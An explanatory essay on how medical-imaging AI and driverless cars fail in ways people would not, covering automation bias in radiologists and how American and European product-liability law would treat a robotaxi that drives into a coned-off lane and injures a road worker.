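Having a doctor check the results works particularly well against mistakes a person wouldn't make, because even a quick look should catch most of them. It helps less when the system misses a hairline fracture, which takes longer to find and which the doctor may miss too.

People and machines also tend to fail for different reasons. According to Liu and colleagues, 60% to 70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception. A radiologist may overlook something faint, or find one abnormality and stop looking for a second. Software examines the whole image every time, but may rely on a misleading feature. Suppose a radiologist misses 6% of fractures and a system misses 4%. Together they will miss only 0.24% if their misses are unrelated, but 4% if the radiologist also misses everything the system misses. Low error consistency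 with people makes a machine's mistakes look strange, but it is therefore useful when a person checks the machine's work.

In several recent studies, machines missed things that people could see. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* concerns children with osteogenesis imperfecta, which makes bones brittle. At least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the software in 86 instances, and the radiologists were right in 76. In 52 of these the software had missed something, and in 16 of the 52 all seven radiologists had seen it. Radiologists are likely to be right when most of them agree, so the 76 out of 86 overstates their advantage. But the 16 unanimous cases are good evidence that the software misses things people would not, and they again involve abnormal bone.

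Similarly, in *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, software missed 15 broken necks on CT scans. Two radiologists had disagreed about seven of them but agreed about the other eight.

A second reader helps less when the fractures are subtle. *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures* covers 197 hip fractures in which the bone had not shifted. Radiologists missed 15 of them and the software missed two. Combining their readings left sensitivity at 99%, the same as the software alone, so the radiologists caught neither of the fractures it missed.

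People can correct many of an AI system's errors. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports that software missed 45 of about 1,100 brain bleeds, while radiologists who could see its results missed 12 on the same scans, so they must have caught at least 33 of the bleeds it missed. The software also raised 293 false alarms, compared with four by the radiologists.

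### When the reader trusts the machine too much

A human check protects patients only if the person is willing to disagree with the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

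| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience protects readers more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers did not change their ratings. Warnings may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a study in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

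Studies of overall accuracy can easily miss this problem. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays, saw a system's feedback and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the system was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). At those rates, feedback would raise average accuracy if the system was right more than about 26% of the time. A hospital's overall results could therefore improve while its doctors became worse at catching the system's mistakes.

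Doctors would probably resist wrong advice more often about an obviously broken hip than about a mammogram, where errors are harder to see. The greater danger with obvious fractures may be that nobody looks. A doctor can check the spot marked by a false alarm, but has no reason to look again after a miss. If a hospital let software clear scans by itself, mistakes that a person would not make would reach patients unchecked. *Multimodal Large Language Model for Fracture Detection in Emergency Orthopedic Trauma* shows how badly this could go with an unsuitable system. The model reported no significant fracture in 568 cases and was wrong in 184 of them, including some broken hips that needed surgery.

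### Why driving is different

A radiologist can spend several minutes on an X-ray and order another scan if it is unclear, whereas a driver supervising Autopilot has seconds to react and must first realize that the car is not going to brake.

In a driverless car, nobody is watching. A remote assistant can advise a car that has stopped and sent a question, though the one in Austin gave the wrong answer. But if the software doesn't recognize that a lane is closed, it may not send a question, and at freeway speed there would be no time to wait for an answer. A company could put a person in every car to watch the road, but that would cost about as much as employing a driver, and the Autopilot crashes suggest that the person's attention would drift. In a hospital, a human check can add little cost, because a radiologist would normally read the scan anyway.

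A hospital can therefore tolerate a fracture detector that makes some mistakes a person would not make, if radiologists read every scan and are willing to overrule it. A robotaxi company cannot count on anyone to catch such mistakes, so it has to fix the software or keep its cars out of situations where they fail. A hospital would face much the same choice if it let a fracture detector send patients home without a doctor's review.

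## American product liability: judging the fleet or judging the crash

A person injured by a driverless car's mistake can sue the manufacturer. The outcome may depend on which evidence the court uses to decide whether the system is defective. It could use the total record of all copies of the system (*fleet-level judgement*) or the system's behaviour in the crash that caused the injury (*crash-by-crash judgement*).

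A hypothetical crash shows why it matters whether courts judge the fleet or the crash. A company runs 4,000 robotaxis, which have 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same roads. One night, an empty robotaxi drives between the cones closing off the right lane of a highway and hits a road worker, breaking both his legs. The brakes, steering and sensors all worked. The car's logs show that the software detected most of the cones but did not infer that the lane was closed.

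The worker sues the company over the design of its software. The company might object that it sells rides, not cars, and that American courts have traditionally applied product liability to products and not to services. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) argues that courts should drop this rigid distinction for AI, which can cause harm on a massive scale. Assume the court agrees and treats the car and its software as a product.

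### What people expect of a car near cones

The consumer-expectations test goes back to Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law. The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted the section in the 1960s. Restatements do not bind courts, but many courts follow them. Section 402A describes a defect partly as "a condition not contemplated by the ultimate consumer", as quoted in a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship. Most cases at the time concerned manufacturing defects, such as a soda bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack.

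The worker has a strong case under this test. Almost everyone expects a car to stay out of a lane closed off by cones, and jurors can decide that without an engineer's testimony. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court reserved the test for cases in which people know from everyday experience what minimum level of safety to expect. The worker was never a customer, but courts generally let injured bystanders sue too.

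*The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (Marchant and Lindor, 2012) noted that the test was losing favor in many states and that courts considered it particularly unsuitable for technical questions. How software should weigh a drifting truck against a distant cone would be a technical question, but whether a car should drive through a row of cones is not.

The company could argue that people expect robotaxis to be safer than human drivers, and that its robotaxis are. Its record is relevant to what people may expect, but it might not help, because passengers who hear that a fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes will probably become more confident that its cars notice cones. The company could instead warn the public that its cars occasionally enter closed lanes. A passenger who read the warning could take another taxi, but the worker could protect himself only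 by giving up road work.

### The small fix that would have prevented the crash

Most American courts now use some form of the risk-utility test for design defects, according to Sharkey. The Restatement (Third) of 1998 went further and required the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey adds that courts have not widely adopted that requirement in full, but that a plaintiff who can point to a better design has a stronger case in any court.

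The worker's expert proposes an alternative design in which the car treats a lane as closed whenever the software detects three or more cones in a line in front of it. An engineer might need a few weeks to write and test this rule, and it would have saved the worker's legs. The company's safety record does not rebut this argument, because the test does not compare the car with human drivers.

Marchant and Lindor predicted that after almost any crash, an expert would be able to find an adjustment that would have prevented it, because driving systems are so complex. The cost of that adjustment will seem small compared with a death or a serious injury. Jurors should consider only what the manufacturer knew when it made the vehicle, but once the crash has revealed the missing safeguard, they assume that the manufacturer should have thought of it.

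Hindsight can have a very large effect. Suppose the company's engineers can list 1,000 untested situations, and finding, writing and testing a rule for each would cost $50,000. They expect five of these situations to cause a serious injury before the next major software release, at $3 million each, but they do not know which five.

| When someone considers the rule about cones | Chance of a serious injury | Expected harm | Cost of the rule |
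|---|---|---|---|
| Before any incident, as one of 1,000 untested situations | 0.5% | $15,000 | $50,000 |
| After several cars have entered closed lanes without hurting anyone | 20% | $600,000 | $50,000 |
| In court, after the crash | 100% | $3 million | $50,000 |

Writing all 1,000 rules would cost $50 million and prevent $15 million of harm, so a reasonable company might leave them out. After the crash, jurors see a single rule that would have prevented $3 million of harm for $50,000. They may find a defect even though the company made a sensible decision given what it knew at the time.

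Earlier incidents change the calculation without relying on hindsight. If several cars had already driven between cones and the engineers put the chance of a serious injury at 20%, the rule would clearly have been worth adopting. Under the risk-utility test, what the company knew about this fault therefore matters much more than how safe its cars are on average.

Even without earlier incidents, the company would struggle to present a closed lane as one obscure situation among 1,000, because crews close lanes every night. Inhuman failures often happen in ordinary situations like this, since people reliably handle situations they meet often. A manufacturer can foresee that its cars will drive near cones and can test them there, even if it does not foresee how its software will fail. Marchant and Lindor accept that the argument against liability is much stronger when a fault was hard to foresee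 or fix and came from a trade-off inherent in the safer design, but few coned-lane crashes would fit that description.

### Checking the fix across the whole fleet

The proposed rule could also cause rear-end crashes, because cars would brake for stray cones. Once the company knows about the earlier incidents, it can expect the rule to prevent $600,000 of harm. The rule still makes sense if the rear-end crashes would cause $100,000 of expected harm, but the company was right to leave it out if they would cause $700,000.

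The company can run the proposed rule on recordings of its fleet's past trips and count how often the cars would have braked for no reason. The expert's design would run in all 4,000 cars, so the fair comparison is between the whole fleet with the rule and without it. Evidence that the rule would have stopped one car on one night is not enough to show that it makes a better design.

Jurors may not be receptive to the argument that a product is safe overall. In the 1990s, General Motors defended pickup trucks with fuel tanks outside the frame, where a side impact could set them on fire. The company argued that any tank location makes some fires more likely and others less likely, and that its trucks were at least as safe overall as most vehicles. Marchant and Lindor report that this argument mostly failed to persuade juries. A Georgia jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages, although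 an appeals court later reversed the judgment.

In federal court, a plaintiff generally cannot use a software repair made after the crash to prove that the software was defective. The rule does not protect records from before the crash, such as an engineer's report that cars had been driving between cones. Those records could show that the company already knew about the fault.

In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Celone et al. on Architecting Candor*, 2026), Michael Celone and colleagues argue that this risk discourages AI companies from documenting the causes of incidents, which leaves engineers without the information they need to prevent the next one. Sharkey instead expects liability to push companies to test and monitor their products. She points to prescription drugs, where lawsuits have uncovered dangers that regulators missed.

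Both effects are plausible. The temptation not to investigate is probably strongest for near misses, because companies have to report crashes to NHTSA anyway. A court could reduce that temptation by treating a failure to investigate near misses as unreasonable in itself, so that a company would gain nothing by not investigating.

### When a malfunction is enough

An injured person often cannot say what went wrong inside a product. Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) lets a jury infer a defect without proof of a specific one. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and must not have been caused solely by something else. The Restatement's example is a new aircraft whose wings fall off in normal flight. The victims do not have to show whether the defect came from manufacturing or design.

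This malfunction rule would help the worker a good deal, since an expert analysis of the company's software could cost more than he can hope to recover. He would argue that a car does not ordinarily drive through a row of cones unless something is wrong with it. The company could blame the crew for setting the cones too far apart, but its own logs show that the software detected most of them.

A more promising reply is that no driving software is perfect, so even a well-designed system will have some accidents that do not result from a defect. The fleet's record is relevant to this argument, but it may favor the worker. Suppose the company's cars encounter 100,000 closed lanes a year and enter ten of them. Cars with that record normally notice cones, so driving into a closed lane looks like a malfunction. If they entered a third of all closed lanes, the failure would look more like a limit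 of the design, although the design would then be easy to challenge under the risk-utility test.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in July 2026 that the Restatement (Third) handles AI malfunctions badly because it defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended. An airbag maker intends the bag to inflate under certain physical conditions, so a bag that does so has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is hurt. But developers typically give safety software a goal such as "do not crash". Every crash then counts as a malfunction, and the developers are liable even if they were careful and the crash was unavoidable. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on measures that reduce harm.

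Suppose an automatic braking system prevents 90 of every 100 crashes. If each of the other ten counts as a malfunction, a manufacturer that installs the system pays for ten crashes, while one that leaves it out pays for none because the drivers are responsible for all 100.

Geistfeld would return to Section 402A, which he reads as a kind of warranty against malfunctions that frustrate consumers' expectations. The court would decide whether the software had performed more dangerously than consumers expect. Adequately warned consumers do not expect a product to be free of risk, so a crash alone would not prove a malfunction.

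His concern is reasonable for many crashes. When a child runs out from behind a van and a robotaxi cannot stop in time, the car has failed to do what its makers intended, but that is poor evidence of a defect. The concern applies much less to the coned-off lane. There, the company would probably lose under Geistfeld's test too, unless a general warning about imperfect software changes what people expect of a car near cones. His approach would mostly protect manufacturers from paying for crashes that careful drivers also have.

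Courts might reach a similar result by describing the software's function more precisely. If its function is to keep the car out of lanes closed by cones, the worker's crash is a malfunction and the collision with the child is not.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes adding a malfunction rule to the law of negligence. The rule would let an injured person take a case to the jury without further evidence when a model "clearly contravenes legitimate expectations of safe performance". Ramakrishnan is writing about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, but a car that drives through cones would seem to meet the same test.

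Both scholars may influence what courts do. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page lists them first among the participants in a project to draw principles for AI from existing tort law. The ALI's Council approved the project in October 2024. Geistfeld is its reporter, who leads the drafting, according to Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes into Focus*. The ALI scheduled a meeting of advisers and members on a draft for June 26, 2026, and its summer newsletter, the *ALI Reporter* (2026), still listed the project as current. The finished principles will not bind courts, but judges facing their first case about a driverless car may well consult them.

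### Geistfeld's case for judging the fleet

Geistfeld had made a broader case for fleet-level judgement in 2017. People drive in millions of different ways, but a fleet of automated cars in effect has one driver, the software that controls every car. He therefore proposed that when a fully functioning system causes a crash, courts should evaluate the system with data from the whole fleet, regardless of the circumstances of that crash.

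Under his proposal, a manufacturer would meet its duty to design the software safely if testing before release showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. It would also have to warn consumers about the remaining risk, which it could do by disclosing the annual premium for insuring the vehicle. NHTSA could turn both requirements into federal regulations, so that manufacturers would face the same obligations in every state.

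This approach would let a manufacturer know before releasing its cars whether it had done enough, and would prevent jurors from using hindsight to raise the standard. It would also give companies a strong reason to collect good safety data.

If the company's tests before release were as good as its later record, its cars would easily pass, because an 80% reduction in injury crashes makes them five times as safe as human drivers by that measure. The worker could then win only under one of the exceptions. Geistfeld would keep manufacturers strictly liable when the software malfunctions because of a programming error, so much would depend on whether the failure to recognize the closed lane was such an error or an inherent risk of a working system. The two are hard to tell apart in software that learns from examples, because it can misread a row of cones even if no engineer wrote a faulty instruction.

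Geistfeld would make another exception for injured bystanders, letting them sue for negligence if the manufacturer had failed to treat consumers and bystanders equally in its design. The worker might win on this ground if engineers had made the cars less sensitive to cones to give passengers a smoother ride.

### Does a good record excuse cheap, known faults?

Read literally, the 2017 proposal would excuse some of them. In the earlier example, machines cause 300 deaths a year where human drivers would cause 1,000. They would meet the standard even if a cheap update could prevent 30 of the 50 deaths from inhuman failures, and they would still meet it if their manufacturer let the total rise to 500.

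Testing before release also reveals little about faults that appear later. Waymo's first wave of school-bus violations came from an update to a fleet that already had a good record. A more defensible version of the proposal would require new evidence for each major update and end the protection once a manufacturer knew about a fault it could fix cheaply without making the cars more dangerous in other ways. Courts would then have to examine particular faults again, and manufacturers would lose some of the certainty Geistfeld wanted to give them.

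Some engineering standards already require attention to particular faults. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), carmakers applying ISO 26262, an international standard for vehicle electronics, identify hazards one by one and reduce each until its risk is no longer unreasonable. The standard does not explicitly require them to add up the total risk. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, does cover overall risk. A company that followed ISO 26262 but defended the coned-lane crash only by citing total risk would have to explain why it had not addressed this hazard.

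Fleet data can also count against a manufacturer if the court looks at the share of closed lanes that its cars enter, because good performance in ordinary traffic doesn't affect that figure. If attentive drivers entered one in a million of the closed lanes they encountered and the company's cars entered one in 10,000, the cars would make this mistake 100 times as often despite having 80% fewer injury crashes.

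### Holding the software to a driver's standard

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, would judge each crash separately. *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". An injured person could then sue the manufacturer for negligent driving, much as if a person had been at the wheel. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2023) sets the standard at the care people would expect of an attentive, unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances.

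The worker easily wins damages from the company under this rule, because an attentive driver would not have driven between the cones. If the company showed that he was partly to blame, for example because he stepped out of the work area without looking, the court would reduce or refuse damages as it would in a case against a human driver.

The fleet's record would not affect the finding of negligence. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that someone who saves 1,000 lives doesn't get "a coupon for one free homicide". A driver with a perfect 40-year record is still responsible for running a red light while drunk. Guilt depends on the facts of the case, though a person's history can affect the penalty. Koopman and Widen also name road workers among the groups that might object to being put in more danger to make everyone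 else safer.

In a negligence case, the court has to decide who should bear the cost of one mistake. It does not have to conclude that the company's software is a bad driver, and human drivers or their insurers also pay for rare mistakes. Comparing the software with a single driver could still be misleading as a measure of how well it drives. Its record covers far more driving than any person does in a lifetime and will inevitably include some bad mistakes, which is a good reason not to judge it a bad driver from one crash.

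The approach is also cheaper for injured people, because a lawyer could prove negligent driving with video of the cones, without hiring engineers to analyze the software. In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, Koopman (2023) proposes using negligence for everyday crashes and reserving product liability for its more usual role. The lower cost matters most for modest injuries, because few lawyers would take on a complicated product case to recover a few thousand dollars.

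Courts would still have to decide how good the imaginary driver is. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts two versions. Waymo compares its cars with a driver who is always attentive and never tired, while Koopman prefers a "careful and competent" driver who also adapts to the situation. In the case of the child whom a Waymo car struck in Santa Monica, a court using Waymo's standard would look mainly at reaction time, while one using Koopman's would ask whether the car should have been driving more cautiously near a school with double-parked cars. The choice would make no difference in the road worker's case, because either driver would have stayed out of the lane where he was working.

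A human standard can also excuse easily avoided faults where people would fail too. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across an unlit road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Marchant and Bazzi's *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), a human driver would probably not have seen her in time. But the car's laser sensors reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, and Uber had disabled the automatic braking. If the court considered only what a human driver could have done, Uber might owe nothing for the car's driving. Under the risk-utility test, leaving automatic braking enabled would be an obvious alternative design. Koopman and Widen would keep product liability available, which matters in cases like this.

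### What juries are likely to do

Marchant and Bazzi expect juries to judge autonomous vehicles harshly and to award larger and more frequent punitive damages than in earlier vehicle lawsuits. They argue that jurors tend to distrust exotic technology and may react especially badly when a product sold as safer hurts someone.

It also predicts that companies will face claims over crashes they did not cause. An automated car has such good sensors that a lawyer can nearly always argue it should have avoided a crash that another driver caused. In December 2017, a motorcyclist collided with a self-driving General Motors car in San Francisco. The police blamed only the motorcyclist, but he sued and the company settled. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that he would have sued if the car had been an ordinary one.

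Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's relatives too. Settlements like these left few verdicts to study, so the predictions come from psychology and from lawsuits over other vehicles. The *Benavides* verdict partly fits the predictions, because the jury awarded heavy punitive damages against Tesla but put most of the fault on the driver.

Marchant and Bazzi also list circumstances that affect jurors' sympathy. Compliance with industry standards can help a manufacturer, while secrecy, exaggerated safety claims, and the manufacturer's own cost-benefit analysis can hurt it. A company benefits under the risk-utility test from weighing the cost of a rule about cones against the injuries the rule would prevent, but jurors may be angry to learn that it did so.

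A robotaxi company might not get to show the jury its safety record. According to Marchant and Lindor, courts in lawsuits over all-terrain vehicles have generally stopped manufacturers from presenting figures that compare the vehicles with snowmobiles or motorcycles. Courts considered the figures irrelevant and likely to prejudice the jury, but allowed them when the plaintiff had already introduced risk statistics. Manufacturers could then use the figures to argue against punitive damages. The robotaxi company would have a better case for presenting its record, because its cars do the same job as human drivers, whereas few people buy an all-terrain vehicle instead of a snowmobile.

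The fleet's safety record is probably most relevant to punitive damages, which are meant for outrageous conduct. A company that has greatly reduced injuries and had no warning of the fault has not behaved outrageously. If it knew that its cars had been driving between cones and kept them on highways anyway, a low crash rate would be a much weaker defense. The record is a poor reason to reduce the worker's compensation, because his injuries cost the same however safe the fleet is.

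### Does liability keep safer cars off the road?

Marchant and Lindor worried that liability could deter manufacturers from developing cars that would save lives. In a federal study they cited, the driver was the main cause of 5,096 of 5,471 crashes, and the vehicle was the main cause of only 130, or about 2%. When software does the driving, the manufacturer becomes responsible for mistakes that would have been the driver's, so its costs can rise even as the number of crashes falls.

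In *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, Smith (2017) agreed that the industry would probably bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie" of crash costs but concluded that existing law was probably compatible with automated driving. If manufacturers can predict their costs, they can include them in the price. But buyers may notice the higher price of the car and overlook the savings on insurance. Smith suggested that driverless taxis would avoid much of this problem, since passengers would pay the costs gradually through their fares.

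Suppose human taxi drivers in a city cause $100 million of harm a year, and they and their insurers pay for half of it because many drivers carry little insurance. Robotaxis making the same trips would cause $20 million of harm. Even if the robotaxi company had to pay for all of it, it would pay $20 million, compared with $50 million for the human drivers and their insurers. Under Widen and Koopman's rule, the company would pay less, because it would owe nothing for crashes that a careful driver could not have avoided.

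The company would lose this advantage if juries made it pay more than two and a half times the actual harm, which punitive damages could do. Punitive damages are also unpredictable. Smith distinguishes a company's actual liability costs from its uncertainty about them, and either can lead it to raise prices or delay a launch. Judging each crash separately is therefore unlikely to deter a company from launching a much safer system if damages stay close to the harm done, but occasional enormous awards might, especially if the company is small and could not survive one.

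Congress limited the liability of childhood-vaccine makers in 1986 because it feared that lawsuits would drive many suppliers out of business. Lawsuits have not threatened the supply of driverless cars in the same way so far. Waymo has kept expanding, but its parent company can afford large legal bills, and smaller competitors may be more cautious.

Protecting manufacturers from lawsuits also weakens their incentive to keep improving their products, as Marchant and Lindor acknowledge. A limit on punitive damages for companies that had no warning of a fault would weaken that incentive less than a general exemption for fleets with good records. Under the limit, the road worker would still receive full compensation for his injuries, and the company would still have a financial reason to train its cars to handle cones correctly.

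## European product liability: what the public is entitled to expect

The road worker whose legs a robotaxi broke in a coned-off lane would bring a different case in Europe. American courts use several tests for a defect, but the European Union (EU) has one. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, or that the law requires. An injured person does not have to propose a better design or show that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's new law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), keeps the first part of this test, which dates from 1985, and explicitly covers software.

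### When the new rules apply

A directive instructs member states to change their own laws. The new directive covers products that companies first place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. The original text used December 9 instead, which would have left products first sold that day under neither directive. The EU corrected the date in May.

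Most member states are late. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed the necessary laws, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another twelve countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no visible progress. Austria has since consulted on a draft, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In Germany, Nicolas wrote on December 1 in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) that the new rules would cover apps and AI systems from December 9. Northern Ireland also has to adopt the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, while the rest of the United Kingdom keeps a law based on the 1985 version.

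An injured person generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until the country has turned it into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, the test for a defect would be much the same for the road worker, but he might not benefit from the new rules on software and proof.

### Who has to pay

The robotaxi company would have trouble arguing that it sells rides and not products. Under the directive, software is a product, and a company that develops a product for its own use is still a manufacturer. If the company had bought its driving software from a supplier and the software was defective, the worker could claim the full amount from either.

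Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. The directive removes this defense when the defect comes from software they still control, including an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. A company whose update caused its cars to pass stopped school buses, as Waymo's did in 2025, therefore could not use this defense.

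The worker could claim for his injuries but not for damage to tools he used only for work. National law would determine whether he could also claim for pain and suffering. In Germany and France he might not need a product claim, because traffic law makes a vehicle's keeper or insurer pay for most injuries to people outside the car, whoever was at fault. A defect would then matter mainly because it could let the insurer recover the money from the manufacturer.

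### What a court has to consider

Article 7 requires courts to take all circumstances into account and lists nine. Seven of them could matter in a crash like this one.

| Circumstance | How it could matter |
|---|---|
| Presentation, design and instructions | Advertising that stresses safety could raise expectations |
| Reasonably foreseeable use | Crews close lanes every night, so driving near cones is ordinary use |
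| Ability to learn after release | The company could not blame behavior that its software had learned |
| When the product left the manufacturer's control | The company can still update its cars, so a court could judge the software as it was on the night of the crash |
| Safety requirements | Breaking a mandatory rule would count against the company |
| Recalls and other safety interventions | A recall over closed lanes would be evidence of a defect, but not enough to presume one |
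| Failure of a product whose purpose is to prevent damage | This matters more for automatic emergency braking than for a robotaxi |

The list does not mention human drivers or the cost of a safer design, but courts can still consider both because they must consider everything relevant. Much of the disagreement among judges and scholars is about how much weight these two factors should have.

Under Article 7, releasing a better product or an update does not by itself make the earlier version defective. If the company updated its cars a month after the crash to recognize closed lanes, the worker could not win on that fact alone.

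The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) goes further on unpredictable software, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behavior causes harm. Taken literally, this would cover almost any surprising crash, but a preamble only guides interpretation, and the worker still has to establish a defect. Because of the preamble, though, a European company would gain little by showing that no engineer wrote a faulty instruction, whereas Geistfeld's American proposal separated programming errors from the inherent risks of a working system.

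### When a court presumes a defect

The worker has to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them. Under Article 10, however, a court must presume the defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, if the car did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the harm during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

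The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A car that drives between cones toward a road crew seems to be about as obvious a malfunction. The company could reply that nothing malfunctioned, since the brakes, sensors and software worked as designed. This would be a defence only if a malfunction had to be a departure from the design. But the directive does not distinguish manufacturing defects from design defects, and a bottle can also explode because its designer made the glass too thin.

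A better objection relies on the preamble, which justifies the presumption on the ground that nobody disputes the defect in such cases. A company that seriously disputes the defect might therefore argue that the presumption does not apply. But the presumption would be useless if it disappeared whenever the defendant objected. Courts will more likely ask whether almost anyone would consider the failure a defect.

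If the worker failed on this point, he could still rely on a rule for technically complex cases. When proof is excessively difficult despite the company's disclosures, he only has to show that a defect is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and adds that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works. Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding versions of this rule, although Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this.

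The obvious-malfunction rule helps victims of errors a human driver would not make more than victims of familiar kinds of crashes. If a robotaxi brakes slightly too late for a pedestrian who steps out in heavy rain, she may be as badly hurt as the road worker, but the crash does not obviously point to a malfunction. To prove a defect, she would probably need the company's data and an expert to interpret it.

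Under the directive, a person with a plausible claim can obtain relevant evidence from the company, and a court can require the company to present it in an understandable form. The most useful evidence for the road worker would be records of earlier drives into closed lanes. Countries differ on how much work a company must do. Denmark's draft lets courts order companies to create new documents that organize existing information, while Finland's covers only how companies present the evidence they already have, according to Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*.

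The company also owes nothing if it proves that even the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the software was under its control. This defense would not help after a crash among cones, because anyone can test whether a car stops for a row of cones. It might help if the failure came from a new kind of attack on image classifiers. Freeman and colleagues note that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden plan to keep this defense, but Finland's draft does not include it.

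### Tampering and careless drivers

Under Article 13, a manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim full compensation even if a third party helped cause the harm. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The rule applies only once a court has found a defect, and a vulnerability is a defect only if it makes the product less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

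Suppose vandals move the row of cones at night so that it leads traffic into the closed lane. An attentive person would follow the cones, so a robotaxi that does the same is probably not defective. Suppose instead that the vandals only put stickers on the cones, and the car drives through the row because its software no longer recognizes them. Any driver would still see cones, and the worker would have a good argument that the car was defective. If the court agreed, the company would owe him the full amount and could try to recover some of it from the vandals.

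The case is harder if only an expert could have designed the stickers, unless researchers had already reported the attack to the company and an update would have stopped it.

The rule on third parties would also have changed the outcome of *Benavides v. Tesla*. Tesla owed the victims only about a third of their compensatory damages, because the jury put most of the fault on the driver. Under the directive, it would have owed them the full amount, though it could have asked the driver to contribute. It would have owed no punitive damages, because the directive provides only for compensation.

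The driver's inattention would not necessarily have prevented a finding of defect either. The preamble counts some misuse as foreseeable, including mistakes people make with machinery because they lose concentration. McGee's many strikeouts went well beyond an occasional lapse, but Tesla's logs had recorded them.

### Infected blood, pacemakers and artificial hips

Judges in Europe dealt with rare failures in beneficial products long before driverless cars. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), more than 100 people sued in England after catching hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period when these people were infected, they had no test to find it. The judge, Michael Burton, held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, even though transfusions save many lives and most bags of blood were clean.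 He refused to consider whether the authority could have avoided the infections, because European product liability law makes manufacturers liable even without fault.

Under the ruling, a harmful characteristic lowers what the public may expect only if the characteristic is well known and socially accepted, according to a commentary summarized in Litigation Letter's *Product Liability*. Patients in general had not known about the infected blood, let alone accepted it.

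By this reasoning, neither the lives that robotaxis save nor the difficulty of programming them would help the company. The comparison is not exact, though, because Burton treated an infected bag as a "non-standard" product that differed from the clean ones. The car that hit the worker ran the same software as the rest of the fleet, so it was a standard product, for which Burton's approach allows more comparison with rival products.

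In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a manufacturer had found that a component in some of its pacemakers could deteriorate and drain the battery early. Surgeons replaced the pacemakers of two German patients, and the patients' insurer wanted the manufacturer to pay for the operations, although nobody had shown that these two devices were faulty. The EU's Court of Justice held that a national court may treat every device in a group as defective if the group has an abnormal risk of failure. It reasoned that patients who depend on a pacemaker are entitled to expect a particularly high level of safety.

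The Court made a fleet-level judgement, but it worked against the manufacturer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 patients would die within a year without a pacemaker, one would die with a sound pacemaker, and two would die with a pacemaker from the flawed group. The flawed devices would still save 18 lives per 100 patients, but patients who had them would be twice as likely to die as patients with sound ones. The Court measured the devices against the safety that patients could expect of a pacemaker, not against having no pacemaker. A court that took the same view of robotaxis would compare software that misses closed lanes with software that notices them, rather than with human drivers.

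The new preamble contains a similar rule for products from the same series as one already proven defective. If one person proves that a version of driving software is defective because of how it handles traffic cones, the next person injured in the same way may not have to prove the defect again.

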